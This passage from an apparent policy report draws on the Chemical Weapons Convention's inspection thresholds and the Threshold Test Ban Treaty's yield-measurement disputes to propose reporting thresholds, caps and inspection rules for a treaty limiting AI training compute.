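The higher threshold for inspection halves the number of Schedule 2 sites that inspectors have to cover. For Schedule 3, it removes only 26 of 400 sites, because nearly every plant that makes these chemicals makes them in bulk. A separate inspection threshold saves effort only if much of the declared activity falls below it.

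Inspectors visited 18% of the eligible Schedule 2 sites in 2024 but only about 3% of the sites in each of the last two categories. At that rate, they would visit a site in either category roughly once every 30 to 40 years. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, down from 241 in each year from 2015 to 2019.

Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in these 200 inspections, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three were at sites that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. Inspectors on routine visits thus spend much of their effort finding incomplete or incorrect declarations. That would be useful under a compute treaty, where an omission that is only a nuisance for a small run could lead to an accusation for a run near the cap.

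The Convention also limits yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and other production sites in each country to three plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those categories, up to 20. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections, or 8% of its sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2%. The rule spreads the burden fairly among countries, but each site is least likely to be inspected in the countries with the largest industries. It would suit AI badly, because a few countries carry out most of the large training runs.

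Apart from routine visits, any member can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state may learn the exact site only 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. No member requested one in 2024, and none is known to have done so since the Convention came into force. This may be because the threat deters cheating or because states do not want to make a formal accusation that could turn out to be wrong, but the record does not show which.

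Even serious doubts about Syria went through other channels. From 2014 onwards, a special OPCW team raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its weapons programme. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. By the end of 2024 the team had resolved only seven issues. The case is a poor guide to ordinary industry because it concerned a weapons programme and a hostile government, but it shows that a declaration can remain in dispute for a decade when the inspectorate cannot force an answer.

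States have been reluctant to use challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a government that estimates a foreign run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP should not count on the challenge inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Routine inspections are easier to accept politically because a declared amount above a threshold triggers them, and no state has to accuse another.

### Choices for training runs

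Drafters have to decide whether declaration and inspection should start at the same level. A single threshold is simpler, and it leaves no range where developers can file poor declarations that inspectors are unlikely to check. The main argument against it is the inspector time it would require. The average Schedule 2 inspection in 2024 took about 18 inspector-days. At that rate, 200 inspections of training runs would take 3,600 inspector-days, slightly more than the OPCW spent that year on all its inspections and special missions.

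Two thresholds therefore look better for compute if many declared runs are small. For example, with a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, routine inspection could start at 10^23. A government would have to overestimate a run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP elevenfold to place it above the cap, so inspectors could leave most such runs alone. The authority could review the inspection threshold after a year or two of declarations, and drop it if most declared runs were above it, as with Schedule 3.

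The Convention has a weakness that a compute treaty should not copy. A site's declared amount determines whether it is open to routine inspection, so nobody routinely checks a plant that reports 9.9 tonnes of a Part B chemical. Under a compute treaty, inspectors could visit a small random sample of the runs declared between the two thresholds. Even with only a few visits a year, no developer could rely on a low figure to keep inspectors away.

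The treaty must also say what each total covers. Counting each run separately matches the cap, but a developer could carry out thirty runs of 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, 2.7 × 10^23 in all, without declaring any of them. Counting by developer and year would require the developer to declare them. Counting by site, as the Convention often does, suits factories better than AI, because one run can use several data centres and one data centre can serve many developers. Counting by calendar year alone would split a run that lasts from November to February. The two thresholds and the cap need not use the same unit, and Schedule 3 already combines a plant threshold with a site threshold. One workable combination is to apply the cap and the inspection threshold to each run, and to require a declaration when either a single run or a developer's total for the year exceeds the reporting threshold.

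Finally, the text should state what the authority must do when it receives a declaration. The OPCW must monitor Schedule 1 facilities systematically and inspect new Schedule 2 sites above the inspection threshold within a year of their first declaration. It randomly selects which Schedule 3 sites to inspect. For sites below the inspection threshold, it has few duties beyond keeping the declaration on file and sharing parts of it with other members on request.

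The last duty may matter most for disputes between governments. On request, the OPCW gives other members a list of declared Schedule 2 and 3 sites with their locations, main activities and the names of the chemicals, but not the quantities. Leaving out the quantities protects trade secrets, and the list is still enough for a government that wants to know where the factories are. Under a similar rule for AI, a foreign government would learn that a run existed but not the utilisation and chip-hours behind the developer's 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so its own estimate would be no better. If the band is meant to make estimates converge, other governments must either see the inputs or trust an inspectorate that has seen them.

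The timetable also needs to be faster. The run in the opening case took 16 days. If it took place in January 2027, the Convention's calendar would not require a report on past activities until the end of March 2028. The five-day notice for unplanned activity is a better model, although the authority would need staff who can read a declaration within days.

A compute inspectorate would also need reliable funding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. A compute inspectorate that depended on contributions from the countries with the largest AI industries would risk the same problem. A fee paid with each declaration, which could rise with the size of the run, would make it less dependent on any one government.

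## Using declarations to settle measurement: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives little guidance on how to measure an activity just below a prohibited limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, offers much more experience. The limit was roughly ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb, and each country had to estimate the size of the other's tests from thousands of kilometres away. For most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1990 the two governments added lower tiers to the treaty, with extra checks on tests planned above 35 and 50 kilotons.

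### A limit without the data to check it

According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the treaty's limit was probably set at 150 kilotons because that interfered least with American weapons development. They write that seismic stations abroad could also have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. The limit did not apply until the end of March 1976, and both countries used the interval to test large warheads. The American ones had two to seven times the permitted yield.

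The treaty's protocol on declarations required each side to test only at designated sites, announce its tests in advance and describe the local geology. Each side also had to disclose the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, so that the other could compare the declared yields with the seismic signals it had recorded.

This exchange was to begin only when both countries ratified the treaty, and for years neither did. President Carter preferred a complete test ban. Later, senators hesitated because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, although ratification would have brought the data to measure them better. The governments observed the 150-kiloton limit from 1976 but did not exchange the data until June 1988. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by requiring declarations from signature, before the cap takes effect.

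### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, called P waves, that travel through the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, correct for distance, and convert the result to a logarithmic scale called magnitude. They average the magnitudes from many stations, then convert the average to kilotons using a formula based on explosions of known yield.

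The American government kept its own formula secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

The formula works for Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits these waves well. An explosion there produces a larger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, so the Nevada formula overestimates the yield unless analysts subtract a correction from the magnitude.

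American officials had evidence of this problem well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska, and the Nevada-based formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The government applied no correction to Soviet tests until 1977, when an Air Force review panel accepted that one was necessary. The panel chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

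The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows what the published formula gives for such a test.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Basis | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American practice before 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | Official American value from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's value for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |
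| 0.5 | The value that would put the test at the limit | 150 kilotons |

The same recording could therefore indicate a test at more than four times the limit or one close to it. Evernden and Marsh based the figure of 0.45 on two independent kinds of evidence. They compared P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are hardly affected by the hot rock under Nevada. They also used the time P waves took to arrive, since rock that weakens the waves also slows them down.

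Their correction did not clear the Soviet Union completely, because it still put several of the largest tests between 155 and 195 kilotons, with an average of about 175. Evernden and Marsh expected details of the rock or the formula to explain these results, but conceded that nobody had yet shown this. An error of 0.05 in the correction would have accounted for the average.

### What a factor of two means

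Officials usually described the accuracy of seismic estimates as "a factor of two". This uncertainty factor means that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. If the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half will fall between 118 and 190.

A congressional research agency examined these figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). The study calculated where the actual yield probably lies when the estimate is 150 kilotons:

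| Level of confidence | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75–300 | 100–225 | 115–195 |
| 80% | 96–236 | 116–195 | 126–179 |
| 50% | 118–191 | 130–173 | 138–164 |

A range of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons can thus describe a method with a factor of 1.3, 1.5 or 2, depending on the confidence level. An official can make a method look good or bad by choosing the level. The meaning of "a factor of two" also changed from 90% confidence in 1974 to 95% later, so the same words came to describe a more accurate system. Any compute treaty that mentions measurement accuracy should also state the confidence level.

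The overall uncertainty combined random and systematic error. Random error varies from test to test and can push an estimate up or down, so analysts can reduce it by averaging estimates from many tests. Systematic error, such as a wrong correction for Kazakhstan, pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

Using several kinds of wave also reduces random error. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, combining them reduces it to about 1.5. The same arithmetic could apply to separate estimates of a training run's compute, provided they do not share an assumption such as utilisation. The United States continued to quote a factor of two based on P waves alone. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most seismologists thought a factor of 1.5 was already achievable for Soviet tests near the limit, and that calibration could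 bring it close to the 1.3 achieved in Nevada.

### Treating uncertainty as room to cheat

In 1987 a Defense Department witness, Robert Barker, told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons could, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. He then discussed the military value of violations at 300 to 450 kilotons. The ends of the range were correct, but the testimony suggested that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit and expect to appear compliant.

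Van der Vink and Paine point out that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates, a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 kilotons or less. It was equally likely to produce an estimate above 600 kilotons, and the Soviet government could not know in advance which way the random error would go.

A weapons programme that needed a series of tests above the limit also could not rely on measurement error to hide them all. On the same assumptions, a single 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of producing an estimate at or below 150 kilotons, but three such tests have less than a 1% chance of all doing so.

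Even so, an estimate above 150 kilotons would not prove a violation, because about half of all permitted tests at exactly 150 would produce one. If the United States had accused the Soviet Union only when an estimate exceeded 300 kilotons, the risk of a false accusation over a 150-kiloton test would have been 1 in 40. But it would have missed half of all 300-kiloton tests and about seven in eight 200-kiloton tests. A wide range of estimates from a single test could therefore raise suspicion without proving a breach. A series of tests would narrow that range, since the average of ten estimates with purely random errors has an uncertainty factor of about 1.25.

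Systematic error is more useful to a cheater, who may learn that foreign estimates are always too low. In this case the error worked against the Soviet Union, because the American correction made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

Governments could make the same mistake with training compute. If outside estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a minister may hear that a developer who declares 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP "could have used 1.6". That is the far end of the range, and a developer who actually used 1.6 × 10^24 could not count on an estimate as low as 0.8 × 10^24. The developer may, however, know better than the Soviet government did how foreign analysts will err. If analysts always assume 40% utilisation, a developer who reaches 55% knows their estimates will be too low.

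### The case for the charges

Some arguments that the Soviet Union was cheating were better than those that misused the uncertainty range. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, compared Soviet tests with one another. Tests at the same site send waves through the same rock, so an error in the correction affects them all equally and cannot explain a change in their relative size.

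The tests after 1978 looked about twice as large as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were near the limit of 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. If the later tests were within the limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield. The Heritage Foundation found the second possibility hard to believe. It argued that the Soviet government stretched every arms control agreement and needed large tests for the warheads on its new intercontinental missiles.

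The comparison between tests was sound, but the conclusion depended on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union may have held back in the first years, especially since American officials had privately protested about tests that their uncorrected formula put far above the limit. The argument about missiles was weaker. Evernden and Marsh identified five tests conducted on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect. Using the correction they considered right for that site, they estimated yields of 400 to 500 kilotons. These yields matched the intelligence estimates for the new Soviet warheads, so the Soviet Union could have tested those warheads at full yield while it was still lawful.

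The Heritage Foundation acknowledged that nobody could prove a violation scientifically and based its case on the Soviet government's likely motives. That is a reasonable way to judge an adversary, but the accused government cannot use any measurement to refute such a charge.

The statistical evidence pointed towards Soviet compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number exceeded it. The estimates for both countries were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

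Van der Vink directed this study and co-wrote the 1993 article with Paine, so the two sources are not independent. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. It therefore matters that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a similar conclusion. One of its programme leaders told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 the administration nevertheless repeated the charge of "likely" violations.

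### Measuring beside the explosion

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates made from a distance with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

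The administration estimated CORRTEX's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. That figure assumed a type of rock the Americans already knew, a condition officials often left out when they compared CORRTEX with seismic methods. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

Analysts must also decide which part of the recording to use. For an American test with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, one time interval gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower interval, chosen using earlier tests in similar rock, gave 60 kilotons, so even measurements taken close to the explosion needed calibration.

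In 1988 the two governments tried seismic and close-in measurement together. Technicians from both countries worked at the Nevada test site from April. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* described a plan for two explosions, one there in August and another at Semipalatinsk about four weeks later. Each side would use both methods at both sites.

CORRTEX embarrassed the Americans by measuring the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the country's seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. Van der Vink and Paine treat the discrepancy as an ironic footnote, and TASS clearly welcomed it, but one test is a poor basis for ranking CORRTEX against seismic measurement. If the yield was 140 kilotons, the highest CORRTEX reading was about 16% too high, well within a factor of 1.3.

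The US State Department announced that the test conformed to the treaty, and the chief US negotiator said that neither side had a problem with it. They could say so because the Americans had designed the device and knew what yield to expect. If a Soviet test had produced the same readings a few years earlier, the United States might well have added it to its list of likely violations.

An inspector with direct access to a data centre could get a similar result. If chip logs gave a total of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP for a run declared at 0.9 × 10^24, the difference could come from repeated calculations or a faulty counter. The treaty would need to specify beforehand how accurate the logs are and what happens when a reading is slightly above the cap.

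### The lower tiers of 1990

Negotiators completed a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The protocol gives each side rights that depend on the planned yield of the other's test. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the tiers:

| Planned yield | What the protocol provides for |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | On-site inspection |
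| Above 50 kilotons | Measurement of the shock wave near the explosion, as well as on-site inspection |
| Above 150 kilotons | Nothing, because the test is prohibited |

It also provides for seismic monitoring. The testing country must give at least 200 days' notice of a test that qualifies for these checks, which leaves time to bring in equipment and drill a hole for the cable. Under a separate understanding from the 1970s, which FAS quotes in full, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year are a matter for consultation rather than a violation.

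The cap is three times the threshold for close-in measurement and a little over four times the threshold for inspection. These ratios are far smaller than the gap ratio of 100 in the AI drafts, although the right ratio for compute depends on the size of its measurement errors. The 200-day notice period would be impractical for a 16-day training run. Inspectors could shorten the notice period by installing monitoring equipment in large data centres before anyone plans a particular run.

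The tiers depend on the yield the testing country says it plans, so a government could try to avoid inspection by announcing 30 kilotons and exploding 160, above the treaty's limit of 150. Seismic stations around the world would detect an explosion that large, and even an estimate with an uncertainty factor of two would be very unlikely to confuse the two yields. Satellites, by contrast, may miss a cluster large enough to reach a compute cap, so a threshold based on planned compute would need random visits or chip records to catch a developer who declares a tenth of the real figure.

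### What ended the accusations

The order of events suggests that the lower tiers did not settle the dispute. The two governments exchanged calibration data in June 1988 and carried out the joint experiment that August and September. In President Bush's first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The new protocol, which contained the lower tiers, was not completed until four months later.

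The tiers did lead to ratification. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, after senators had objected for years that they could not trust the measurements. The negotiations, which began in November 1987, also produced the joint experiment, so the effort to agree on tiers helped generate data before any tier applied.

Calibration was the better remedy for the technical problem. The Office of Technology Assessment called it the most important single step for reducing uncertainty, because most of the systematic error came from geological differences between the test sites. Some support came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of those tests, a station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements fitted the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, which was as good as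 the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX. But four tests are a small sample, and the yields were the Soviet Union's own figures.

The Heritage Foundation had warned that a government that was cheating could supply false yields for its calibration tests and so make all its other tests look smaller. The joint experiment offered a safeguard, because American technicians measured a Soviet explosion on site and could compare the result with distant seismic recordings. Declared data are much more useful for calibration if the other side can check at least some of them.

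Politics mattered at least as much. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the measurement problem to delay a complete test ban, which they opposed for other reasons. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only at announced tests and cannot detect secret ones. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw these limitations as "virtues". The administration also rejected a proposal for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

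This suggests that better measurement will not end a dispute while one side has other reasons to keep it going. Some officials who made the charge may have been sincere, and the Heritage Foundation wanted larger American tests whether or not the Soviet Union was complying. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and the accusation was less useful to those who had made it.

A compute treaty could use calibration in much the same way. In the opening case, the developer's 29% utilisation and the foreign government's 40% correspond to the two test sites. A government that applies the utilisation rate from its own data centres to everyone else's will make the same error for every run. It could correct this by estimating several declared runs from outside and comparing its estimates with logs that inspectors had checked.

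Calibration would not last as long for AI, however, because a new chip, number format or piece of software can change utilisation within months, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same. A developer could also make the calibration runs unusually inefficient so that later runs looked smaller. Inspectors would do better to choose the runs themselves, at random from those declared, and to repeat the calibration for each new type of chip.

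### How little testing followed

The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used its new rights on a Soviet test. Russia had carried out no tests by the time van der Vink and Paine wrote.

The United States carried out a little over a dozen more tests before Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. The protocol had some effect on at least one of them, called Hoya. Soviet scientists spent several weeks at the Nevada site in the summer of 1991 watching preparations for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas*, but they were not there for the explosion that September. The Department of Energy gave Hoya's yield only as between 20 and 150 kilotons.

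There were too few tests to tell whether the lower tiers would have prevented disputes over several years of testing near the limit. Earlier, between 1976 and 1990, the two countries carried out about 500 underground tests. If the data exchange had begun when the limit did, they could have spent those years correcting their estimates.

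## Setting the gap between the reporting threshold and the cap

The gap ratio R, which is the cap divided by the reporting threshold, is much larger in the AI drafts than in the 1990 nuclear testing protocol. Neither ratio seems to come from a calculation that a drafter could reuse. But most reasons for having a declaration band imply something about its width, and the arithmetic is simple enough to repeat for any cap.

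### Errors in forecasts and estimates

The gap between the reporting threshold and the cap should be wide enough that an undeclared run rarely reaches the cap because of a forecasting error. If developers must declare a run before it starts, they have to rely on a forecast of how much compute it will use. A developer that honestly expects to stay below the threshold files nothing, so if its forecast is far too low, the run could reach the cap without a declaration.

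Errors in compute estimates tend to multiply, so a forecast of half the true figure is about as likely as one of double. Statisticians describe such errors with a log-normal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. If F is the uncertainty factor, the standard deviation of that curve is

σ = ln F / 1.96.

A run that ends at the cap goes undeclared when its forecast is below the cap divided by R. To limit the chance of this, R must be at least

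exp(z × σ),

where z is 1.96 for a risk of 1 in 40 and 3.09 for a risk of 1 in 1,000. With an uncertainty factor of two, σ is 0.354, so R must be at least 2 for the looser standard and about 3 for the stricter one.

| Uncertainty factor | Minimum R if 1 run in 40 may slip through | Minimum R if 1 run in 1,000 may slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
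| 5 | 5 | 12.6 |

A factor of two probably overstates the error in developers' forecasts of their own runs, since they know the size of the model and how much data they plan to use. However, the formula covers only random error. If developers tend to extend runs that are going well, and the typical run ends at 1.5 times its planned compute, the minimum gap rises from 3 to 4.5. A simple remedy is to require developers to declare a run as soon as they learn it will cross the threshold, as the AI Act does. The authority would get less notice but would still receive the declaration.

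Foreign governments make larger errors in estimating a run's compute, so they need a wider gap. When a run stays just below the reporting threshold, outsiders have no declaration and may have to estimate its compute from the finished model's performance. Epoch AI does this for some models whose developers publish too little, by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI checked the method against known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24.

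If that interval describes individual errors, the uncertainty factor is about 5. With R at 3, a foreign government using this method would wrongly estimate that about 1 in 11 runs just below the reporting threshold had exceeded the cap. With R at 10, the share would fall to about 1 in 400. The risk of false accusations over undeclared runs is therefore a better reason to set R above 3 than developers' own forecasting errors are.

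### Warning time and splitting

A wider gap also gives the authority more time to react. Let R be the ratio of the cap to the reporting threshold. If a run proceeds at constant speed and ends at the cap, 1 − 1/R of its duration remains when it crosses the threshold. That is 67% when R is 3, 90% when R is 10 and 99% when R is 100.

A cluster of 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation takes 14.6 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap is 3 times the reporting threshold, the authority would have 9.8 days between the run crossing the threshold and reaching the cap. It would have 13.2 days if the cap is 10 times the threshold, and 14.5 days if it is 100 times. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 therefore gives the authority a little over one more day. The largest runs last about 100 days, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and for a run of that length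 the same change would give it nine more days.

On a very large cluster, the gap ratio hardly affects warning time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the whole facility could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes. Raising R from 3 to 100 would give inspectors nine more minutes of warning. Under a cap this low, inspectors can get useful warning only from a fixed notice period before the run starts.

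The risk that developers will split a training run into undeclared parts is a stronger reason for a very wide gap. To exceed the cap this way, a developer needs more than R parts, where R is the cap divided by the reporting threshold. That means at least 4 parts when R is 3, 11 when R is 10 and 101 when R is 100. Extra parts add little to the cost of training, because the developer can save the model at the end of one part and load it at the start of the next, but they create more chances of discovery. If each part had an independent 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 8% for 4 parts, 20% for 11 and 87% for 101.

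The assumption of independence makes a wide gap look more effective than it is. If the same team runs all 101 parts in the same building, someone who misses the tenth may also miss the hundredth. A rule that adds related runs together would help more than any choice of R, but a wide gap still helps when the authority cannot tell which runs are related.

### How quickly algorithmic progress closes the gap

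The gap ratio R also determines how soon more efficient training lets a run below today's reporting threshold match models trained at today's cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln R / ln g years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
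| 10-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 1.2 years |

When MIRI explained its thresholds, it cited a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. Several analyses of recent models suggest faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a 16-fold or 60-fold fall, depending on how it combined results for different levels of capability. It measured how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute, which is the kind of progress that matters below a cap. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

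Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. One common way to estimate this rate is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Often only a handful of models qualify, so a single unusual one can change the estimate enormously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

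*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It comes from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for better hardware, so it doesn't directly measure training compute. Tenfold a year is a reasonable planning figure for a reporting threshold, with threefold as the slow case. At tenfold, a gap ratio of 100 lasts two years, about half as long as MIRI's original figure implies.

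A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more as training compute grows. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If nobody may train above the cap, the gains from these changes stop growing. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, such scale-dependent changes explain 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for improvements that do not depend on scale.

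This is encouraging for anyone designing a band, but it is weak support for a narrow one. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI considers both important, and models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute.

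Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a particular problem. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the copy would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That would be above the reporting threshold if R were 100 but below it if R were 10. The developer could also distill an older model trained with more compute than the cap now allows.

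### How many filings to expect

A wider gap covers more training runs. Nobody appears to publish a count of these runs, so the best guide is the number of known models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. They found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324.

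In the table below, the second column gives published counts and the other two are rough estimates.

| Reporting threshold | Known models above it | New models a year | Filings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Hundreds by April 2024 | 600 | 1,200–3,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 by May 2025 | 200 | 400–1,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50–100 by mid-2025 | 25–50 | 50–250 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, and possibly 22 more | 15 | 30–75 |
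| 10^26 FLOP | 2 by April 2025 | 10 | 20–50 |

The figure of 200 new models a year is based on the known total rising from 81 to 324 in about 14 months, though some of that rise reflects better searching. The 10^22 row assumes three times as many new models, and the 10^24 row assumes that half the known models appeared in the latest year. The 10^25 figure is the average since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and the 10^26 figure is Epoch AI's projection for 2025. The last column allows two to five filings per published model, to cover failed runs, unreleased models and separate post-training. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 builds on V3, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would treat them as at least two runs.

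Raising R, the ratio of the cap to the reporting threshold, increases the number of filings, and the size of the increase depends on how many small models the counts miss. Kumar and Manning (2025) found in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that each tenfold range of model size receives roughly ten times as much total training compute as the range below it. That implies about the same number of models in each range, so raising R from 10 to 100 would double the filings. But their data cover only notable models. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models far below the frontier could be at least four times its projections, in which case filings could rise fivefold.

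The estimates in the table are probably too low for late 2026 and will become more so. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, a run of 10^22 costs about $10,000, which many university groups could afford. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, and at that rate the same run would cost about $1,400 in five years. A cap would also increase the number of runs in the band, because developers that would otherwise train larger models would train just below the limit.

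The number of staff this caseload requires depends on what officials must do with each filing. If an official needs two days to check a declaration, 3,000 filings a year would occupy about 27 people. For comparison, the OPCW already keeps records on about 5,500 declarable sites. If officials had to approve and monitor each run, which might take 20 days per run, the same caseload would need about 270 people. A gap ratio of 100 is therefore manageable in a system of notices but much harder to justify for the licensing that the AI drafts propose.

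### Runs too small to detect

A duty to declare is weaker if nobody can discover that a developer ignored it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This limit depends mainly on how buildings get rid of heat. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators can use the same air-cooled equipment as hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

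Power records show a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the level of a 100-chip cluster, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as such a cluster.

The limit of 10,000 comes from a single public study that tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but the sample included only four of the smaller facilities. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state could conceal clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, and estimate that around a million chips may have no known owner.

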